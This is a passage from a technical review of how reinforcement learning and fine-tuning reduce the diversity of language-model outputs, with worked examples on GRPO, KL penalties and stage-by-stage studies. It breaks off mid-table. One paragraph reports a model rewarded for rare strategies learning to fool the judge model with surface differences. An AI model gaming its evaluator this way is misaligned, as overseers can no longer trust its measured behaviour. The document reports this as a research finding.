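Suppose a model gives only two answers to a prompt, A and B, and both earn a reward of 1. Let p be the probability of A, and let training adjust the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)). With a step size of 1, the score-function update raises the log-odds by 1 − p after a sample of A and lowers them by p after a sample of B.

Starting from 50%, one sample of A raises the probability of A to 62%. Three more in a row raise it to 71%, 76% and 80%. The chance of drawing four A's in a row is 17%, and four B's are equally likely. So in about a third of runs, one answer reaches 80% after four samples.

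The average update is zero, because p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift. But the typical step shrinks as one answer becomes rare, from 0.5 at an even split to 0.03 when p is 99.9%. The walk soon moves away from an even split and spends most of its time where one answer has nearly all the probability, much like the Gaussian component that lost its weight and almost stopped moving.

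Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, where K is the number of samples per prompt. Recovery is still possible, since a single sample of B would raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.27%, but training may end before B is sampled. In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, the model answers each problem only 160 times, so an answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 15% chance of appearing at least once.

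### What a baseline changes

Most training algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = ( reward − group average ) / group standard deviation

If every answer in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the prompt produces no update. In the example above, the random walk would stop.

If the group also contains wrong answers, correct ones still compete. Suppose training adjusts a separate score, or logit, for each answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and all correct answers have the same advantage, a. One update then changes the log ratio between A and B by

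step size × a × ( number of A's − number of B's )

In a group with three A's, one B and four wrong answers, a = 1 and the log ratio rises by twice the step size. The more probable of the two correct answers usually appears more often in a group, so it usually gains on the other. Lochab and colleagues show that the ratio therefore grows on average, and grows faster as the gap widens.

Sampling noise is not even necessary. Suppose the model starts with 30% on A, 20% on B and 50% on a wrong answer, C. Following the exact gradient of the average reward gives these results:

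| Accuracy | A's share of correct answers | B's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 69% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

The ideal training step from Huang and colleagues, described in the previous section, would multiply the probabilities of A and B by the same factor and keep them at 60% and 40%. The narrowing here comes from taking ordinary gradient steps on the logits. In a real language model, answers share parameters, so their probabilities will follow a different path during training. Lochab and colleagues checked the mechanism in a small simulation with three correct outputs. The output that was most common at the start took over, and when all three started out equally common, an arbitrary one took over.

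Their remedy, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), adds a penalty for dividing probability unevenly among correct answers. In practice, this shifts more of the update to the rarer correct answers in each group. Suppose a group has two correct answers, one nine times as probable as the other, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5. The common answer then gets 30% of the total update and the rare one 70%, instead of half each. A correct answer that does not appear in the group still gets none of the update.

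They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 competition problems. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, pass@64 was 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO. Pass@1 was 2.0 points lower for the smallest model and almost unchanged for the other two. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 13.3 points, or four problems out of 30.

### Training on problems the model can already solve

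Chen and colleagues study which problems cause the narrowing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. After epoch 5, accuracy on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed at about 72%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight samples grew from 16% to 64%.

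On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 hardly changed between epochs 5 and 20, going from 37.3% to 37.7%. Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues use *overtraining* to mean continuing to train on a problem after doing so can no longer improve the measure of interest. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied.

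One correct answer in eight samples is weak evidence that the true success rate is near one in eight. For a problem with a 0.5% success rate, there is a 4% chance that at least one of eight samples will be correct, and pass@256 is only 72%. Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty with a Bayesian estimate, which still assigns 97% of the potential gain to problems with no correct answers.

They tested the idea by updating the model only on problems with a given number of successes. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both harder benchmarks, even though these updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes. This is good evidence about which updates lower pass@256, but it does not explain why those updates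 narrow the output. The account relies on the drift described above to explain that.

Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by its estimated potential gain and skips problems with four or more successes. It also reduces the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones. The table shows pass@256, with REINFORCE as the ordinary training method.

| Benchmark | Before training | REINFORCE | With gating |
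|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

These figures come from one run per method, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. Gating had a lower pass@1 than GRPO on OlympiadBench, at 37.1% compared with 39.6%. Stopping training early recovers much of the loss in pass@256. For a method that also gave correct answers less weight, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%.

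Chen and colleagues also argue that a falling pass@256 can hide newly acquired abilities. On three held-out benchmarks, the starting model failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After ordinary training, the model solved 38 of these, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model could solve. They calculate that a change is unlikely to be due to chance if the model gave at least five correct answers before training and none after, or the reverse. Only 3 of the 38 gains meet that standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the evidence for lost abilities is much stronger.

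### Noise that accumulates over many updates

Huang and colleagues isolate the effect of sampling noise by giving every answer, right or wrong, a reward of 1 with no baseline, and training the model at each step on its own latest samples. The average update is zero, as in the two-answer example. They prove that the expected entropy still falls at every step if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible updates.

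The two-answer example shows why this condition is necessary. From an even split, one update with a step size of 1 lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.663 nats, whichever answer is sampled. From a 90–10 split, the expected entropy rises slightly, from 0.325 to 0.327 nats, because sampling the rare answer has a large effect. Entropy is concave in the log-odds only while the more common answer has a probability below about 82%. The walk still ends up near the extremes, but the expected entropy does not fall at every step.

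Huang and colleagues ran the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with school mathematics problems. Entropy rose after some updates and fell after others, but trended downward overall. They then gave every answer a reward of −1. The theory again predicts a decline in entropy, because the average update is still zero and the noise is just as large. This holds even though the negative reward makes common answers less likely each time they appear, which might seem likely to make the output more varied.

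In the two-answer example at 90–10, a reward of −1 lowers the log-odds of the common answer by 0.1 nine times in ten and raises them by 0.9 one time in ten. Entropy therefore usually rises a little and occasionally drops sharply. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the language model, which supports accumulated noise as a separate cause.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, they found that using a baseline slowed the fall in entropy while the final training reward stayed about the same. This fits the explanation, since baselines reduce noise, though the reported settings use a single random seed. Their other remedy is the penalty from the previous section that applies only to the distribution over correct answers. It is estimated by computing log(π/π₀) for each correct answer and subtracting the average over the correct answers in the group. Subtracting the average cancels out a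 general rise in accuracy, but the method needs at least two correct answers per group.

### Entropy as a measure of narrowing

Researchers often track the entropy of the model's choice of next token, and call a large, lasting fall *entropy collapse*. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured entropy and accuracy during training in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Huang and colleagues describe the relationship as approximately linear, with accuracy rising as entropy falls.

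Part of this relationship may be harmless. If ρ is the accuracy, the entropy of whole answers is

H = h(ρ) + ρ H(correct answers) + (1 − ρ) H(wrong answers)

where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, which is at most 0.69 nats. Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 20 nats and wrong ones 60. Raising the accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers the total from 48.6 to 28.5 nats, although neither group has become less varied. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. A shift towards correct answers cannot explain a fall in pass@k, however.

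Cui and colleagues attribute entropy collapse to a covariance between how likely a token is and how much advantage it has. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives a formula of this kind for the change in entropy after one small update:

change in entropy ≈ −step size × Cov( log π(token), π(token) × advantage )

Training lowers entropy when it favours tokens that are already likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and advantages of 1 and −4. The covariance between a token's log-probability and its probability times its advantage is 0.35, so an update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.035 nats. If the advantages had the opposite signs, the update would raise the entropy by about the same amount.

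KL-Cov, a remedy from Cui and colleagues, adds a KL penalty only for the tokens with the highest covariance. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies it to 0.02% of tokens. Lochab and colleagues found that KL-Cov raised average pass@64 by about 2 points over GRPO for two of three models and lowered it by 0.8 points for the third. A related method, Clip-Cov, limits updates where this covariance is high. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but does not always prevent it.

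Clipping also affects entropy. PPO and GRPO use it to stop rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a set fraction, often 20%. A token at 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) finds that raising the upper limit preserves more of the updates that increase entropy. Raising it has no effect if each batch of samples is used for only one update, because the probabilities have not yet changed when that update is computed.

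More entropy is not always better. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also varied the limit on decreases. At 10%, entropy rose throughout training, and at 20% or more it fell almost to zero. Accuracy was lower at both extremes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping clearly influenced entropy in its experiments, which conflicts with the one-step estimate of Cui and colleagues, and questions whether entropy directly affects performance. *What Broke & Why* also describes runs in which low entropy was productive. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse have less accurate confidence in their answers.

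Token entropy is also a poor measure of how varied a model's solutions are. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of equations in a correct solution that did not appear in other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO and 0.215 for UCPO, but 0.154 for GRPO with an entropy bonus. An entropy bonus can add variety in wording or in wrong answers without producing more ways to solve the problem.

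### Errors in estimating the KL penalty

Adding a KL penalty to counter these effects may not work as intended. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examine programs that estimate KL(π||π₀) from the model's samples and then differentiate the estimate. They find this approach in open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. The table shows the result of differentiating three common estimators.

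| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/π₀) | Reverse KL | Zero |
| log(π/π₀) + π₀/π − 1 | Reverse KL | Gradient of forward KL |
| ½ ( log(π/π₀) )² | Approximately reverse KL | Gradient of reverse KL |

Changing the model's parameters changes both the log ratio at each sample and how often each sample appears. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect. For log(π/π₀), the result is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and does not hold the model near the reference. The second estimator adds a term that averages to zero and makes the estimate less noisy, but the gradient of this term averages to the gradient of KL(π₀||π).

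Tang and Munos confirmed this in simulations with 100 possible answers, where the second estimator led to the optimum for a forward-KL penalty instead of the tilted target. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, the second estimator and the correct gradient gave about the same reward at a given distance from the reference. They suggest this was because the model stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were nearly equal. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while the second estimator made little progress.

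Another common error is to compute the penalty separately for each token, ignoring how an early token affects later ones. The correct gradient weights each token's ∇log π by the sum of the log ratios for that token and all later ones, and it reduced the reverse KL faster in the imitation test. Subtracting the whole answer's penalty from its reward, as described earlier, avoids both errors, provided the program treats the penalty as a constant when differentiating.

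Given Tang and Munos's results, a study that reports a KL penalty failing to preserve diversity may have tested a forward-KL penalty, or no effective penalty at all. Tang and Munos did not measure diversity themselves.

### Which effects depend on reverse KL

The drift occurs because each new batch of samples comes from the updated model. In supervised training on a fixed data set, by contrast, a rare answer in the data keeps producing updates even if the model almost never gives it. The drift does not require a reverse KL. At β = 0 the objective contains no divergence from the reference model, so the direction of a KL penalty cannot be the cause. When Huang and colleagues rewarded every answer equally, each step fitted the model to its latest samples by maximum likelihood, which minimises a forward KL, and the entropy still fell. Overtraining does not depend on reverse KL either.

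The direction of the KL divergence affects how strongly a penalty counteracts the drift. Suppose two answers have equal rewards, the reference model gives them equal probability, and training has moved the model to 90–10. With β = 0.01 and a step size of 1, a correct reverse-KL penalty pulls the log-odds back by an average of 0.002 per sample. Without a baseline, the noise from the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 per sample. The total pull grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the total noise grows with its square root, so at this split the pull would take about 23,000 samples of the same prompt to match the noise.

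The pull from reverse KL also weakens as an answer disappears. At a 99.9–0.1 split, its gradient is 0.007β, compared with 0.5β for forward KL. A forward-KL penalty is therefore much better at restoring a nearly lost answer, but only if the program can estimate the penalty. With the second estimator in the table, almost all of the pull comes from samples of the rare answer, which the model being trained produces once in a thousand samples. The reference model would produce it half the time.

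## Where fine-tuned language models lose diversity

Developers usually fine-tune a language model in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation with a method such as DPO, then reinforcement learning. Researchers can sample answers after each stage to see where variety disappears. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, so the reverse-KL explanation does not account for any variety lost at that stage.

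### An early misattribution

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) identifies the earliest description of mode collapse in models fine-tuned on human feedback as Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who writes as Janus. The post described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose output was much more predictable than that of its base model, davinci. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

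Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a different method with the same human feedback data. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, describes the method as supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. In its early experiments, text-davinci-002 had collapsed more than models trained with RLHF, some of which had higher entropy than their base models. Janus's observations about the model still held, but they were evidence about supervised fine-tuning.

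Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). According to the summary by Skobelev, Fithian and Han in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), RLHF reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. This comparison cannot show how much diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed, because that requires measuring the base model too.

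### Wording, meaning and strategy

Most studies measure diversity by sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing them. Some also compare answers to different prompts. A model with one fixed answer to each prompt has no diversity within a prompt but may have plenty across prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity in summarisation.

The simplest measures of diversity count distinct words and short phrases. To compare meanings, researchers use a second model that turns each answer into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. They then average the distance over all pairs of answers, where distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The Vendi score uses the same cosines to calculate an effective number of different answers. Suppose 16 answers fall into two unrelated kinds, and answers of the same kind are identical.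 With eight of each, the average distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. With fifteen of one kind and one of the other, the average distance is 0.125 and the Vendi score is 1.26.

Fine-tuning can make a model's stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories from a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Their measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the fine-tuned one, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

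Karouzos and colleagues also measured how often answers contradict each other, on a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values mean more contradiction. On questions about contested values, the same fine-tuned model lost 78% of the base model's diversity in meaning, but its contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. They could not tell whether the remaining contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

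None of these measures reliably detects different ways of solving a problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to a mathematics problem used the same strategy, and found two reasons why standard measures disagree with human judgements. First, correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their strategy, such as the restated problem and common first steps, and the median word overlap was 61%. Second, rewording a solution changes its score even when the strategy stays the same. After light rewording, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, pairs of solutions with the same strategy scored as further apart than pairs with different strategies.

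Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by strategy. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, while human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. Standard measures could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one strategy from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two from three.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed stage-by-stage evidence. They studied 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One is a 7-billion-parameter base model, and the other 12 are fine-tuned versions of it.

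Three of the models belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Another three belong to the Instruct line, which answers directly and was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the other six, called RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

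Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics and story writing. The table shows the average change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
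| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line starts from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning. Its own round of supervised fine-tuning then raised average diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the average distance fell from 0.353 to 0.119 in the first round and recovered to 0.327 in the second. Both rounds used the same training method but different data sets. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources in the second data set, but note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

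DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct line, which had more left before this stage. On CNN/DailyMail, a news summarisation task, the distance fell from 0.223 to 0.075. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to a mode-seeking reverse-KL objective. This is possible, but DPO fits a fixed set of comparisons by maximum likelihood. Its target comes from a reverse-KL penalty, and that target can be narrow because of the preference data or a small β. The experiment does not separate these causes.

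The study also cannot show what a KL penalty does during reinforcement learning, because none of these models had one at that stage. The 93% for RL-Zero is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the RL-Zero models learned little. Their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. One exception is a model trained for longer on programming problems. Its success rate on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, yet its answers were slightly more varied in meaning than the base model's.

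### Sampling temperature and hidden reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier and can exaggerate a loss of diversity. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give either of two answers, which differ in a single token, and a fine-tuned model gives one of them 90% of the time. At a temperature of 1, two sampled answers differ 50% of the time before fine-tuning and 18% afterwards, a loss of 64%. At 0.6, the 90–10 split becomes 97.5–2.5, and the loss is 90%.

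The researchers checked the base model at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, and found that their own settings reduced its diversity by 11%, which is small next to a loss of 62%. But they did not check the fine-tuned models, and the example shows that temperature can affect a fine-tuned model more than its base model.

They also removed the Think models' reasoning before comparing answers, so a model that tried several strategies but summarised its results in the same way would look uniform. To test whether the reasoning format caused the narrowing, they made the Think models answer without reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points, but diversity hardly changed.

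Karouzos and colleagues' summarisation results do not support their conclusion that removing the reasoning does not restore diversity on any task. On TL;DR, a set of forum posts, the final Think model's average distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity also rose sharply on the two news summarisation tasks. The summaries were much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from errors. The conclusion holds for most other tasks.

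### The same stages in other models

Parikh measured diversity with 96 prompts for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree". The table shows the average entropy of 20 answers per prompt, in bits, after each stage of training for three models.

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
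| Tulu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

In all three, the largest drop came at supervised fine-tuning. Part of the drop comes from the model learning to answer the question, since a base model may continue the prompt in some other way. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories. In the largest model, supervised fine-tuning did not change how often this happened, but it raised the most popular answer's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%.

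This suggests that supervised fine-tuning can strengthen a preference the base model already has. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tasks that ask for random output. After supervised fine-tuning, the models gave nearly the same distribution regardless of how the prompt was worded, and the base model had already produced that distribution for some prompts.

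Other studies find larger effects at later stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses a language model to measure how unlikely each new answer is, given the earlier ones. For OLMo-2-7B, diversity fell at supervised fine-tuning, then further at both DPO and reinforcement learning. Parikh also cites a 2026 paper by Mingyi Liu that uses a different measure and places the loss at preference optimisation.

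The models compared here, OLMo and Tulu, all come from the Allen Institute for AI, because few other developers publish a checkpoint after every stage. Tulu 3 starts from a Meta base model, but its fine-tuning data come from the same institute. With different data, the largest drop in diversity could come at a different stage.

### Narrow data and forward KL

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(data||model), which is mode-covering, but it covers the modes of the fine-tuning data, and the base model may have had others.

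Suppose a base model uses two strategies equally often for some type of problem, and a teacher model uses the first in 95% of its solutions. A student that minimises the forward KL perfectly will also use the first strategy 95% of the time, so it loses most of its diversity even though forward KL is not mode-seeking. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this happened in the Think line, whose data came from only two teachers. Reverse KL could still have contributed indirectly, since one of the teachers, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with reinforcement learning and may have passed on a loss of diversity from that training.

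Skobelev and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model's diversity can differ from that of its data. They define the collision probability C as the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For data p and model q,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p||q)

If the forward KL is 0.01 nats, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that fits varied data closely enough must therefore give varied answers.

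They tested this on four small instruction-tuned models, using answers to three large opinion surveys. Before further training, three of the models typically had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as those of human respondents. After training on about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On a set of human-written programs, two models started out more varied than people and two less varied, and supervised fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

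Small data sets can still make a model too narrow. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and training on different small samples gives models that split 70–30 or 30–70. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5. In the experiments, the model that started closest to the human level first became much narrower, with a typical ratio of 2.22 on one survey, and recovered only with more data.

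Many training sets contain just one answer per prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the exact optimum then gives that answer with probability 1. They trained models on everyday decisions in which one option expresses a cultural value, such as individualism, and the other its opposite. Every training example favoured the same side. With supervised fine-tuning, models from three developers soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. They tested RLHF and DPO on one model each, and both methods also shifted answers toward the same side.

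The models also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. Under RLHF and DPO, this decline was greater when the KL penalty was weaker. One-sided data can therefore narrow a model under either a forward-KL or a reverse-KL objective, and a reverse-KL penalty can slow the narrowing.

### Removing wrong answers or losing correct ones

A model can lose diversity simply by making fewer mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with that of correct ones. The loss among correct answers is genuine narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model.

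| Task | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
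| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers. Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares for some tasks, including 83% for IFEval. For MBPP they give 38%, which does not match their averages and may instead be the share of the drop due to removing errors.

The low figure for HumanEval is based on few problems. The base model solved only 14% of the benchmark's problems even once in 16 attempts, and measuring diversity requires at least two correct answers from a model to the same problem. On every task in the table, the base model's correct answers come mostly from easier problems. These may allow fewer approaches, in which case the table understates the narrowing.

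The lost variety is useful for majority voting, which samples many answers and picks the most common one. Voting helps only if the samples make different mistakes. On MATH-Algebra, an RL-Zero model and the final Think model without its reasoning were both about 49% accurate. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

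### Solution modes under checked rewards

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) finds that reinforcement learning can reduce diversity, despite the high diversity of the RL-Zero models. It uses ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. A program checks every answer and identifies which solution it is, so rewording cannot affect the result. The problems include graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, algebra and Python programming.

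If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, their measure is

1 − Σ q_c²

One measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions, which is 1 minus the collision probability among correct answers. Counting distinct solutions can mislead, because the count rises with accuracy. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions. In eight attempts, it finds 1.14 distinct solutions on average. If training raises its accuracy to 90% but shifts the split to 95–5, the count rises to 1.31, while the chance that two correct answers differ falls from 50% to 9.5%.

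d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five types of problem. Their measure fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, the number was as low as 22. They attribute this to the feedback described in the previous section, in which common correct answers get more reinforcement than rare ones.

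Lee and colleagues also found that models used fewer strategies after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In 16 correct solutions, Qwen2.5-3B used an average of 2.30 strategies before training with GRPO and 1.79 afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter version's average fell from 1.96 to 1.76. The smaller model still solved more problems on a harder test after training, with its pass@32 rising from 60% to 64%.

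Rewarding variety did not prevent the loss. Under DIVER, a method that adds a bonus for varied wording, the wording stayed varied but the number of strategies fell to 1.52 for both models. About 81% of the late-training gain in varied wording came from pairs of solutions that used the same strategy. When Lee and colleagues instead rewarded solutions that a language model judged to use a rare strategy, a second judge found even fewer strategies than after ordinary GRPO. The trained model had learned to produce differences that only the first judge detected.

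Differences in measurement and training may explain part of the gap between these results and the 93% for RL-Zero. A model that compares meanings can rate two graph colourings as almost identical even when they are different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues also made eight passes through 384 problems of each type and tested on similar ones, so their models had more opportunity to settle on one solution. Most RL-Zero models barely improved on the tests that Karouzos and colleagues used, and a model that changes little keeps most of its variety.

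The strongest current models produce few different solutions on ModeBench. On 128 graph-colouring problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same problem gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even with 512 attempts per problem, the model missed many known solutions, and on Python problems it found less than 2% of the possible ones. OpenAI has not released the model's earlier checkpoints, so outside researchers cannot tell which stage of training caused this lack of diversity.

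## Replacing reverse KL in language-model training

If reverse KL causes the loss of diversity in fine-tuned models, replacing it and changing nothing else should preserve diversity. Few experiments change only the divergence. Most methods presented as replacements for reverse KL also change the target distribution or the answers the model trains on, either of which can affect diversity by itself.

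### Forward KL from the model's own samples

Forward KL requires samples from the target p, which developers lack. Importance weighting gets around this by sampling from the model π and weighting each answer by how much more often the target would have produced it:

∇KL(p||π) = −E_p[ ∇log π(y) ] = −E_π[ w(y) ∇log π(y) ], where w(y) = p(y)/π(y)

The target can be the tilted target or, when rewards are 1 and 0, its limit as β goes to zero: the *filtered* target, which keeps only the reference model's correct answers. For the filtered target, the weight is

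w(y) = π₀(y) v(y) / ( Z π(y) )

where v(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Z is the share of the reference model's answers that are correct. The program can estimate Z by averaging π₀(y)v(y)/π(y) over the model's samples.

Suppose the reference model gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 5%, and wrong answers 75%. Correct answers have total probability Z = 0.25, so the filtered target is 80% A and 20% B. Suppose training has moved the model to 90% A, 1% B and 9% wrong answers. Ordinary reward training treats samples of A and B alike. Forward KL weights each sample by its target probability divided by its current probability, which is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for A and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for B, so each sample of B has a much larger effect.

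The method's weakness is noise. If B's probability fell to 0.01%, its weight would be 2,000, but it would appear on average only once in 10,000 samples. Most batches would do nothing to restore B, and an occasional batch would push the model very strongly towards it.

An alpha-divergence reduces the noise by shrinking the weights. Wang (2025), in *APO*, derives the gradient

∇D_α(p||π) = −(1/α) E_π[ w(y)^α ∇log π(y) ]

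The table shows w^α in the example. A wrong answer always has a weight of zero.

| α | Weight of A | Weight of B | Standard deviation of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forward KL) | 0.89 | 20 | 1.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 9.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 2.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Near α = 0, every correct answer has a weight of about 1, so the method becomes ordinary training on a checked reward.

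These algorithms are called distributional policy gradients. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) used them in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* to make a language model satisfy constraints while staying as close as possible to the original. To control the noise, they sampled from a separate copy of the model and updated the copy only when the model being trained seemed to have moved closer to the target. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a broad family of divergences.

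Supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's correct answers also minimises forward KL to the filtered target. It needs no importance weights, but like other rejection sampling it wastes the samples it rejects, and the model can overfit a fixed pool of answers.

### One filtered target, several divergences

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) ran one of the cleanest tests in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, keeping the filtered target fixed and varying only the alpha-divergence. Their model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, has 7 billion parameters and writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained it on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They capped large weights because training was otherwise unstable for α of about 0.5 or more. They estimated Z from four samples per problem, and using 128 gave no clear improvement.

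The table converts their values of α, which run in the opposite direction, to Minka's convention.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
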